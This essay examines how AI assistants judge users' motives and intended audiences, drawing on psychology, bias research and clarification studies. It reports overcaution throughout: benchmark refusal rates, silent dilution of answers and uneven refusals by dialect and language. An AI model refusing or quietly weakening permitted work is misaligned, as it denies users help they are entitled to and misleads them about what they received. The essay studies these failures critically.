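Language models learn from text that people wrote, and companies then train them further on people's ratings of their answers. If people tend to see intentions that aren't there, a model could learn the same tendency from either source. Psychologists have described several such tendencies, though later work suggests that some are weaker or depend more on circumstances than they first seemed.

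Rosset (2008), in *It's no accident*, proposed that people assume every action is intentional unless they stop and think again. Participants judged whether ambiguous sentences such as "He set the house on fire" described an accident or a deliberate act. Those who had to answer quickly chose the deliberate reading significantly more often. But Hughes and Sandry (2012), in *Intentional Inferences are Not More Likely Than Unintentional Ones*, found no such effect of time pressure, and their participants responded faster to unintentional actions than to intentional ones.

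Using films of a moving finger avoids the risk that a sentence's wording will suggest intention. Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore (2024), in *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias*, told people that a finger was either pressing a key or being pulled down by a hidden mechanism. The mechanism always moved it, yet participants called the movement intentional on about 60 percent of trials, a bias not far above the 50 percent that guessing would give. Remembering six digits at the same time made no significant difference, which counts against Rosset's view that recognising an accident takes extra mental effort. Tidoni, Merritt and colleagues, in *(Un)intentionality bias in action observation revisited*, found that people judged a bent finger more intentional than a straight one, and concluded that observers combine cues instead of assuming intention automatically.

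This bias matters most when a user may have written something by accident, like the council candidate who copies "inner-city crime" from a party leaflet. It matters less for the tenant, who plainly meant to ask for a letter but may not have said what the letter is meant to do. Monroe, Reeder and James (2015), in *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action*, separate judgments about concrete acts from judgments about more abstract ones. Across five studies, people saw the concrete acts as intentional whatever they knew about the actor's state of mind. "Posting a letter" is a concrete act, while "stirring up the neighbours" is an interpretation.

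Hostile attribution is closer to that second kind of judgment. It means assuming that someone who caused harm, or might have, meant to cause it. In a 2015 study, Dodge, Malone and colleagues gave 1,299 children in nine countries ten short stories each about an ambiguous provocation, and asked what the other child had intended and how they would respond. Children were more likely to say they would retaliate in the stories where they saw hostile intent. The researchers didn't control which intentions the children saw, so this link doesn't prove that one caused the other.

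*Racial and behavioral cues in Black and White children's perceptions* (1980) describes an experiment that showed 40 Black and 40 white boys ambiguous behaviour by Black and white figures. Both groups rated the same behaviour as meaner and more threatening when the figure was Black.

Later work on children complicates the idea of a general hostile habit. Dijk (2018) found that preschoolers with a stronger hostile bias relied more than others on how bad the outcome was, and found no support for the idea that they lacked the skill to judge intent. *Attributional and attentional bias in children with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits* reports that one group of children with conduct problems showed no stronger hostile attribution than typically developing children. An assistant could make the mistake Dijk describes if it saw that a letter might humiliate the landlord and concluded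 that the tenant wants to humiliate him.

People also tend to attribute what others do to their character when the circumstances would explain it just as well. In *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when the students knew that the writers had not chosen a side, they thought the writers of pro-Castro essays liked Castro more than the writers of anti-Castro essays did. Many users of an assistant also argue for positions they did not choose. A press officer who asks for a statement defending a rent increase may privately oppose the increase.

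That result has held up better than a broader claim often made alongside it, that people explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by character. Bertram Malle reviewed 173 studies of this difference in 2006 and found an average effect close to zero.

Models may not simply inherit these habits. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, asked models about a doctor who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatment that never happened. When the doctor reported the fraud, Gemma 4 12B, a small model, rated the doctor's self-interest and wish to harm the colleague lower than human participants did. Four Claude models showed the same pattern. Measurements of Gemma's internal state gave no sign that it detected malice but left it out of its ratings.

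Wu and Shi then used a similar story about an insurance employee and asked for free-text explanations. A wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues appeared in 8.5 to 16.3 percent of people's answers, depending on the version of the story, and in at most 1 percent of Gemma's. When the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, such a motive appeared in 55 to 93 percent of Gemma's answers. When they added an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair, it appeared in 0 to 7 percent.

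People who want a firm letter usually explain what they are angry about, and so reveal a grudge. A tenant who mentions three weeks without heating might move a model from too little suspicion to too much. The experiment doesn't show whether Gemma became too suspicious, because the human participants never read the version with the grudge. It also tested judgments about a character in a story, and a model may judge its own user differently.

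### How often current models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal means declining a legitimate request, or watering down the answer, because the request resembles a harmful one. XSTest, an early test from 2023, included 250 safe questions with alarming wording, such as how to "kill" a Python process. Meta's Llama 2 refused 38 percent of them outright.

Newer models have almost stopped making that mistake, but they still refuse many harmless requests that look more dangerous. In August 2026, Jordan gave six models the XSTest questions and a newer set called FalseReject (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026).

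| Model | Refused on XSTest | Refused on FalseReject |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 15.2% |

The table counts only refusals that the model wrote. For Opus 5, a separate filter stopped another 13 percent of the FalseReject requests before or during the answer. A user can't get past such a filter by explaining what the request is for.

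These percentages don't measure how often models refuse in daily use, because the test writers chose requests likely to cause trouble. In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) argue that any fixed set of questions becomes too easy or too hard to tell models apart. They search instead for requests that a given model handles correctly about half the time.

In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) collected 398 requests that looked harmful but had a harmless purpose. In one, a student on a social media marketing course asks how to impersonate a celebrity on Instagram. The researchers listed what each innocent user needed to know, about 18 items on average, and counted how many of them each answer covered. Answers from fourteen models covered 10.5 to 37.6 percent of the items when the models were given only the request, and 25.1 to 72.1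 percent when they were also given its purpose.

That gap reflects both unnecessary caution and missing information. A model that isn't told about the marketing course can't be expected to discuss brand voice, even if it isn't overly cautious.

In other tests, models err in the opposite direction. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 tasks, each with an innocent, an ambiguous and a malicious version. The twenty models tested almost never refused the ambiguous versions. When they answered directly, 52 percent of the answers were unsafe, compared with 58 percent of vague, high-level answers and 19 percent of answers that first turned the request into a safer task. For a quarter of the ambiguous requests, rewording alone switched a model between safe and unsafe answers.

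A model can also be far too cautious in one field and relaxed in another. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7 percent of benign biology questions, although there were only 12 of these, each asked five times. Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6 percent of all the questions, including the less innocent ones. Most requests in these tests concern dangerous information, so they are weak evidence of how a model would treat an ordinary letter with an unmentioned reader.

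### Who bears the errors

The best-documented case of uneven suspicion involves dialect. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Maarten Sap and colleagues, 2019) examined tweets used to train toxicity detectors. Human raters had labelled tweets in African American English as toxic more often than other tweets, and detectors trained on those labels reproduced the pattern. One detector classified almost half of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with about one in ten of those in white-aligned English. Raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers prompted them to think about its dialect or its author's likely race.

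In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap and colleagues found that raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models also judged people who used the dialect more harshly. Given only a sample of a defendant's speech, the models more often chose conviction for speakers of the dialect, and more often chose death over life imprisonment for murder. Training on human feedback had reduced openly racist statements but had not removed this effect. Those models are now old, and the size of the effect may differ in current ones.

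An assistant that looks for hidden motives could repeat the error in a less obvious way. If a tenant writes the draft in African American English and the assistant misreads it as aggressive, it may wrongly suspect that the tenant wants to intimidate somebody.

Migrants writing in a second language face a related problem. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors of AI-written text. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61 percent of essays from an English exam for non-native speakers as machine-written. Using AI is a different accusation from running a concealed campaign, but detectors of either may treat plain or formulaic English as suspicious. Second-language writers may also leave out softening phrases such as "would you mind", which could make them seem hostile. In the small models that Holmov and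 colleagues examined, a hostile manner and bad intent looked nearly the same internally.

Writing in one's first language doesn't always avoid the problem. *HealMed* (2026) put medical questions to four models in nine languages, with 400 answers per language. GPT-4o refused 0.44 percent overall, but 1.5 percent in Swahili and 2 percent in Zulu. Those two languages accounted for 14 of its roughly 16 refusals. The counts are tiny, and GPT-5.4 refused just 0.06 percent, so the result shows that refusals can be uneven across languages but is weak evidence of how uneven they are today.

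Activists often want help breaking a rule, which makes them resemble people with worse reasons for breaking it. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or illegitimate. In cases that involved no dangerous knowledge, models helped 40.4 percent of the time, compared with 7.1 percent for ordinary rules. They were more willing to help when the rule was a bad one, but still didn't do so in most of those cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped in 64 percent of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 43 percent.

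Satirists are harder to clear of suspicion from the text alone, because satire often copies the thing it attacks. If the tenant asks for a fake press release in which the landlord boasts that cold flats build character, a model could mistake the request for an attempt at impersonation. Labelling the release "satire" would make the intent clear to readers but might ruin the joke. Researchers have measured this problem less than dialect bias, so it is unclear how often it happens.

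### What false suspicion costs

If the assistant refuses a tenant's request, the tenant loses a few minutes and knows to look elsewhere. Silent dilution, or giving weaker help without admitting it, can do more harm. The tenant sends a mild letter believing it is firm, and may wait another month for heat without knowing why.

Companies may still be tempted to have assistants give vague replies instead of refusing. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to imagine having a particular motive, read a chatbot's reply and rate it. Vague replies that seemed cooperative but left out the useful details caused less than half as much negative feeling as flat refusals. It made almost no difference whether the assigned motive was good or bad.

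Participants gave those ratings immediately after reading the reply. None of them had to use it, so none could find out a week later that the letter had failed. The study is good evidence that people find vagueness less unpleasant than refusal, but part of the reason may be that they can't tell what a vague reply leaves out.

Moralising has the opposite problem, since the user sees it at once. If the assistant writes a good letter and then adds a paragraph on treating landlords fairly, the tenant can still use the letter but learns that the assistant thinks they need the lecture. Someone who often gets such remarks because of how they write will reasonably take them personally.

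Zheng, Hu and colleagues cite earlier research in which users became frustrated, trusted a system less and gave up on it when it didn't behave as they expected. Suspicion may also change how people ask. In the simulated conversations of *Useless but Safe?*, GPT-5.4 eventually supplied 65.4 percent of the needed information to users who explained their purpose, and 42.8 percent to those who only objected, rephrased the request or made small talk. This rewards a plausible lie as much as an honest explanation. It also favours people who explain themselves fluently, which puts second-language writers at a further disadvantage.

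### Why some suspicion may be worth its cost

A real campaign can harm people who are not in the conversation. Residents may lose a planning dispute to forty invented neighbours, and a dissident may face hundreds of abusive comments. These people can't correct the assistant or choose another one, whereas a tenant whose request is refused can rephrase it, write the letter alone or use a different tool. That difference is a fair reason to give some extra weight to the people outside the conversation. The *OpenSafeIntent* results also suggest that models already help too readily with some ambiguous requests.

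A low base rate doesn't defeat this argument by itself, because the right response also depends on what each mistake costs. With 90 correct flags and 4,995 false ones, acting on every flag is worthwhile only if

90 × harm prevented per campaign request > 4,995 × cost per false alarm

so the harm prevented must be more than 55.5 times the cost of a false alarm. Suppose that a refusal costs an innocent user 20 minutes. Each campaign request stopped would then cost innocent users about 18 hours in total. A one-line note that takes five seconds to read would cost them less than five minutes. On those invented figures, a response that would be unreasonable as a refusal could be quite reasonable as a note.

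A milder response also prevents less harm. Someone paid to post under forty names will ignore a note about honesty and copy the text. The people most likely to act on the note are not running a campaign and simply hadn't thought about who else would read their message. The note can still help them, but the assistant could provide that help without detecting anyone. The five-second estimate also assumes that the note doesn't sound like an accusation. If it does, the assistant accuses 4,995 innocent people along with the 90 others.

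A doubtful flag is more useful to a company's investigators than to an assistant deciding whether to write one comment, because letting that comment through usually does much less damage than missing the whole operation. This reason for leniency is weaker when a single message could do serious harm on its own, such as a false accusation against a named person.

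## Should the assistant guess, ask, point it out or just do the work?

Suppose an assistant thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the tenant is also writing for the neighbours. It could ignore them, rewrite the letter for them, ask about them or offer a version for each audience. The best choice depends partly on the odds and partly on what an assistant owes the user and everyone else. People take four main positions on what it owes them.

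### Four positions

An assistant that takes the stated addressee at face value writes for the landlord when a tenant asks for a letter to the landlord. If the tenant plans to share the letter in a group chat, the tenant knows this and can easily say so, while the assistant can only guess. The tenant is also responsible for the letter, and so should decide whom it is for. Translators' codes of ethics call for similar restraint.

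The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support part of this position. AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) points out that phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords, are ordinary emails. The malicious part is the web page or attachment, which the model never sees, so a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) concludes that the main defences belong outside the model, for example in email filters. This is a good reason not to infer bad motives from ordinary text, but it doesn't justify leaving out the boiler's history when the neighbours need it, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim it does.

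Some people want the assistant to infer the audience in order to serve the user, because a letter is good or bad only for particular readers. A secretary who knew about the group chat and ignored it would have done the job badly. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* similarly compares the model to "a high-integrity human assistant", which should work to understand the user's goals and clarify uncertain details. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 version says the model should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its literal wording, and should cover every reading of an ambiguous request if it can. The same document warns against privately deciding what someone wants, because the user has to remain in charge.

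Others want the assistant to infer the audience to protect third parties. The landlord can't correct a false accusation before the neighbours read it, and the assistant may be the only one who can catch it in time. Few people would excuse a ghostwriter who wrote forty letters from invented residents without wondering what they were for.

OpenAI's older safety training, which relied on the intent a prompt implied, was close to this position. Yuan and colleagues show that this approach was fragile by giving o3 two prompts that requested the same details about igniting a firework compound from a distance. It answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more like a plan. Anyone with a bad motive could learn to use the wording that gets an answer.

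The remaining position is to judge only the text and its foreseeable effects. Under Yuan and colleagues' newer policy on wrongdoing, the test is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. For the tenant's letter, the assistant would check for unsupported accusations and private details, since people other than the addressee may read it. Two people who request the same letter would then get the same letter, so neither would gain by lying about the reason.

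This position can't ignore the audience entirely, since a text's effects are always on somebody. It also works poorly for texts that are harmless in themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information on social media contributed 50 times as much to vaccine hesitancy as false information did.

### Where they disagree

| Position | Does the audience change what a good text is? | Is the assistant responsible for outside readers? | Can a guess about motive justify less help? |
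|---|---|---|---|
| Take the addressee at face value | Only the stated addressee counts | No, others should deal with misuse | No |
| Infer to serve the user | Yes | Mainly where the user cares about them | No |
| Infer to protect third parties | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the likely harm is serious |
| Judge the text | Only through its effects on likely readers | Yes, for effects it can foresee | No |

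The bicycle shop's two replies to Tom show that what makes a text good can depend on its audience. Assuming that the addressee is the real audience is therefore a poor general way to judge quality, though it often does no harm because many texts suit both.

OpenAI gave a reason for caution in March 2026. Its goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If it trained them to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for everybody. But an assistant can decline to invent a theft by the landlord without having any view about what is good for society. A translator owes Persian readers an honest text even when the client has a different audience in mind, and an assistant can owe the neighbours an honest text too.

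The disagreement about motive matters most to users. If the assistant wrongly guesses that the neighbours will read the letter, the tenant gets a slightly longer letter, whereas a wrong guess about motive can make the letter less firm than the tenant asked for. Most of the people that even a good detector flags would be innocent, so a guess based on one message will rarely justify giving less help.

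When a user states their aim, the assistant doesn't have to guess it. Even Yuan and colleagues' policy, which mostly ignores motive, requires the model to refuse when a user clearly expresses an intent to cause harm. The model must then withhold even general information that it would give to anyone else.

### Choosing a response

Silently writing the letter for the likelier audience takes none of the tenant's time and works well when the guess is right. When the guess is wrong, the tenant gets, without knowing why, a letter with a lot in it that the landlord already knows. The tenant can delete those sentences, but a user who can't read Persian can't fix a Persian translation written for the wrong people.

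One letter can often serve both audiences. "As I wrote on 3, 9 and 14 November, the boiler has not worked since the 2nd" reminds the landlord and informs the neighbours. The assistant should usually try this first, because it doesn't have to know which reading is correct. This fails when the readers need opposite things, as Tom and the bicycle shop's future customers did.

In that case, the assistant can write two versions, which also shows the user its guess about the audience. This works for short texts such as a reply to a review, since the user can read both in a minute, but two versions of a ten-page report would be a burden.

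People make a similar choice in conversation. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 125 people choose replies to questions, such as a customer asking what drinks a bar has. Sometimes they couldn't tell whether the customer would prefer a cocktail or a soft drink. This uncertainty made them more likely to list everything when there were four drinks to mention, and more likely to ask what the customer wanted when there were eight.

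Declining hurts the user the most, so the assistant should decline as little of the task as possible and say what it has left out. For example, it can write a firm letter to a landlord about the boiler but refuse to accuse the landlord of theft without evidence. Yuan and colleagues train models to give a brief reason and suggest an alternative when the models can't safely help with any part of a request.

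### Pointing out a phrase without accusing anyone

The assistant can also tell the user that a phrase has a second meaning. Take the council candidate whose leaflet promises to get tough on inner-city crime. The assistant could add this note:

> Some American readers hear "inner city" as a reference to Black people. If you mean the streets around the station, naming them would avoid that.

The assistant's note is a claim about how readers respond to the phrase, which research can support. It is equally true whether the candidate chose the phrase deliberately or copied it from the party. If the assistant said instead that the leaflet seems to appeal to racial prejudice, it would be making a claim about the candidate's intentions, and one phrase is weak evidence of those.

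A candidate who didn't intend the second meaning can act on the note, while one who did probably learns nothing from it but can no longer say that nobody mentioned it.

The assistant should decide whether to point out a phrase's second meaning based on the phrase and its likely readers, just as a spelling checker underlines the same word for everyone. If only blunt users get the note, it becomes an accusation, even if its wording is neutral. The assistant should leave the note out when few readers would hear the second meaning in that sentence.

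Current assistants may volunteer too few such notes. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on paragraphs that each contained one false statement, without asking for corrections. The models averaged 30.7 percent of the available marks, and the typical answer neither mentioned the error nor repeated it. Models might mention a second meaning even less often, because it is harder to judge than a factual error, but the study didn't test this.

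### When a question is worth asking

A simple rule for asking compares two costs:

chance of writing the wrong text × cost of a wrong text > cost of the question

Suppose a wrong letter wastes ten minutes of the tenant's time and answering a question takes one. If there is a 30 percent chance that the tenant has another audience in mind, writing without asking wastes an average of three minutes, so the assistant should ask. At 5 percent it wastes half a minute, so the assistant should write the letter without asking. The break-even point is 10 percent. If the neighbours are 95 percent likely to be the true audience, the assistant can write for them without asking, because the chance of being wrong is again 5 percent.

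A question is also only worth asking if the answer could change the text. Pranav, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as the best result the assistant can expect after hearing the answer, minus the best it can expect now. In their example, a user requests a picture of a family at breakfast, and the assistant could ask about the food or the wood of the table. The table matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. In the tenant's case, if one letter would suit both audiences, asking about the neighbours has no value, however unsure the assistant is.

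Users can also correct a draft. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that takes this into account. It asks only when the expected value of asking, after subtracting the burden of asking, is higher than the value of acting at once. When simulated users could correct an answer, the method asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections. The other methods in the comparison didn't adapt this way.

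Suppose the assistant writes for the landlord and adds, "I've assumed only the landlord will read this." If that is wrong, the tenant says so and gets a new draft, which takes two minutes in all. The table shows the average time taken, in minutes.

| Chance that the neighbours are the true audience | Write for the landlord and say nothing | Ask first | Write for the landlord and state the assumption |
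|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 30% | 3 | 1 | 0.6 |

For a short letter, stating the assumption is better than asking, at either probability. The case for asking is stronger when the draft is long or the user can't check it.

Asking is also better when a mistake would be hard to undo. If there is a 2 percent chance that forty neighbours will read about the child's asthma, and the tenant would give up two hours to prevent that, the expected loss is 2.4 minutes, so a one-minute question is worthwhile. OpenAI's October 2025 Spec applies similar reasoning to actions on a computer. A user who says "clean up my desktop" may not want the assistant to delete all the files, so the assistant should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's goals, and ask where appropriate.

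People follow this logic only roughly. In a second experiment, Tsvilodub and colleagues described situations such as a friend asking for a pot from "the cabinet". Participants rated themselves about 20 points more likely, on a 100-point scale, to ask which cabinet when there were two instead of one. A third cabinet made no further difference. They were also somewhat more likely to ask when a mistake would do serious damage, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

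### Do models ask, and do users want them to?

In 2025, most models seldom asked for missing information. Sturgeon and colleagues gave the same 20 models questions that lacked crucial information and scored them on whether they asked for it. They averaged 12.8 percent, and twelve scored under 10 percent. An October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9 percent, but its score dropped after almost any addition to the request, such as a word limit. People often set word limits for letters, so this would matter in practice.

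Newer models still have trouble knowing when to ask. *HiL Bench* tested models including GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on programming tasks with missing information, and gave them a tool for asking a person about it. Scale AI reports that when the models had to decide when to use the tool, they solved at most 38 percent of the database tasks and 12 percent of the software tasks. GPT models tended not to notice what was missing and worked from a wrong belief. In 45 percent of one class of its failures, Claude recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Gemini asked more often, but its questions were usually too vague to help.

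A model couldn't do well on this test just by asking about everything. Scale Labs explains that the score for asking combines how many gaps the model's questions uncover with how many of its questions are useful, so asking fifty questions per task would ruin the score. For the tenant's letter, "Will anyone besides the landlord read this?" is a useful question, but "Can you tell me more about the context?" probably isn't.

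Giving a model more time to think doesn't solve the problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications when its reasoning effort was set above low. It seemed to spend the extra effort improving its answer to the question as asked. In a simulated household, their own method satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk, when it had examples from other users. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions.

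Training can also help a model ask better questions, at least about pictures. Pranav and colleagues took detailed image descriptions, hid some of the details and rewarded a small model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. They then tested it with 76 people in 456 sessions. People got closer to a reference image with the trained model than with the original, and they answered fewer questions and spent less time. But a reference image gives the user a definite answer to each question, while a tenant may not have decided how much the neighbours matter.

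The best recent evidence on what users want comes from *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat, and half of them answered two questions before each recommendation. On a seven-point scale, those who answered questions rated the assistant's understanding of their needs at 5.4 and their satisfaction at 5.3, compared with 4.9 on both for the others. Only 17 percent of those who answered questions agreed that doing so took extra effort.

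People who had answered questions also checked the recommendations less. They spent an average of 55 seconds on each one, compared with 81 seconds in the other group, and accepted 60 percent unchanged, compared with 46 percent. Some recommendations broke a requirement that the person had been given. People who had answered questions accepted 52 percent of these, compared with 39 percent in the other group. They accepted 60 percent of the faulty recommendations when the mistake concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43 percent when it didn't.

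The recommendations also depended on people's answers, so the study can't show whether people relaxed because of the questions or because the advice fitted them better. Either could happen with a letter. A tenant who has just explained that the neighbours will read it might not notice that it still mentions the asthma. The assistant should therefore take particular care to check the parts of the letter that its question was about.

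Those participants were paid and had been told to weigh several requirements. Someone sending a letter before work may be less patient. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and still prefer one useful answer straight away.

### A toast, a speech and fifty comments

Nadia is giving a toast at her sister's wedding. She tells the assistant that their father will be there after six years of silence, and asks for "a line about family that he'll notice". The stated addressees are the couple and their guests, but her father is the true audience for that line. She might want to welcome him:

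> There has always been a spare chair at our table, and there still is.

Or she might want to reproach him:

> Thank you to everyone who came to the birthdays as well as the wedding.

An assistant that wrote only for the couple would miss what Nadia asked for. One text can't serve both purposes, and she can't take a toast back, so the assistant should ask which one she intends. Offering both lines would be quicker, but if she is hoping for peace, an unrequested insult to her father could upset her.

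If Nadia wants the reproach, the assistant should mention once that her father can't answer in front of the guests and that the couple may not want a quarrel at their wedding, and suggest checking with her sister. These effects are foreseeable, but refusing would be excessive because Nadia knows her family and the likely harm is an unpleasant evening.

In the second case, a candidate in a seaside town asks for help polishing a speech about second homes. The speech includes the sentence "Local families are being replaced", which in context means that wealthy buyers are pushing up prices. But extremists use similar language for the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory that elites are deliberately replacing white people with immigrants.

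Taken at face value, the request calls only for polishing. But an assistant trying to serve the candidate has reason to mention the phrase, because an opponent could quote it on its own. The assistant could also mention it to protect residents who come from immigrant families, or because of its likely effect on an audience, whatever the candidate intended. All three reasons support the same short note, perhaps suggesting "priced out" as an alternative.

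If the candidate keeps the sentence, that reveals little, since the candidate may like its rhythm or think the worry is exaggerated. The assistant can still finish the speech. If a later draft moves the sentence into a passage about asylum seekers, the assistant can decline to polish that passage because of what the text now says, without guessing at anyone's motives. If the candidate says the phrase is there for extremists to hear, the assistant no longer has to infer the audience.

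In the third case, a user asks for fifty comments in Spanish opposing a lithium mine, "from a farmer, a nurse, a student and so on", to post on a Chilean news forum. Each could be an ordinary comment, so judging them separately would miss the problem. Their foreseeable combined effect is to make readers think that fifty people hold a view when the assistant has seen only one person who does. Because the user has stated how the comments will be used, the assistant can decline on that basis and offer to help the user write one comment under their own name.

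The case is harder when the user doesn't mention the forum, because they might be a novelist, a Spanish teacher or an engineer testing a spam filter. OpenAI's October 2025 Spec rules out questioning the user's intent as a way of deciding whether to refuse. The assistant could instead write something useful for the innocent purposes and less useful for the dishonest one, such as a dialogue between five named characters or comments that are each labelled "sample". But an engineer testing a filter may need fifty realistic, unlabelled comments, and would be right to find the substitute annoying.

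Someone could also request the comments one at a time. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the whole account would then be much easier to judge than any single request. An assistant that refuses to write all fifty mainly stops people careless enough to ask for them at once.

### The privacy objection

An assistant needs to know a lot about its users to guess audiences and motives well, and some people would prefer worse guesses to sharing that much information. *AI as Normal Technology* presents this as a security problem. Extensive access to personal information would make judging a user's intent more feasible, but it also gives attackers more to steal and violates the principle of least privilege, under which a system gets only the access its task requires.

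The objection also applies when the assistant infers an audience only to be helpful. If it remembers Nadia's toast, it keeps a record about a father who may never have used the assistant and can't ask it to delete anything. That record might influence an unrelated letter, or appear on screen when her sister borrows the laptop.

According to Mowshowitz's summary of OpenAI's 2026 Spec, the model should use what it knows about a user in its answers silently or naturally where possible. That suits small things like tone, but it is more troubling when a memory changes whom the assistant writes for without the user knowing. A line such as "I've assumed this is also for the residents' group, like your last letter" would solve that, though it could also reveal the group to someone reading over the tenant's shoulder.

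Asking usually collects less information about the user than guessing does. If a tenant wants help with a letter to their landlord, asking "Will anyone besides the landlord read this?" gets one fact for one letter, and the tenant can ignore the question. Someone who writes a school newsletter every week would soon tire of being asked, so the assistant could offer to save "parents of pupils" as the audience, where the user can see and delete it. There is much less reason to save an inferred motive, such as "wants to embarrass the landlord", because the tenant never said it and it could make the assistant suspicious of later letters unrelated to the flat.

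Taking requests at face value doesn't avoid the privacy problem if companies then look for misuse by reviewing accounts, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest. A person or program has to read many ordinary letters to find the few that belong to a campaign. An investigator could still question whom a tenant's letter was really for, even if the assistant wrote it without asking.
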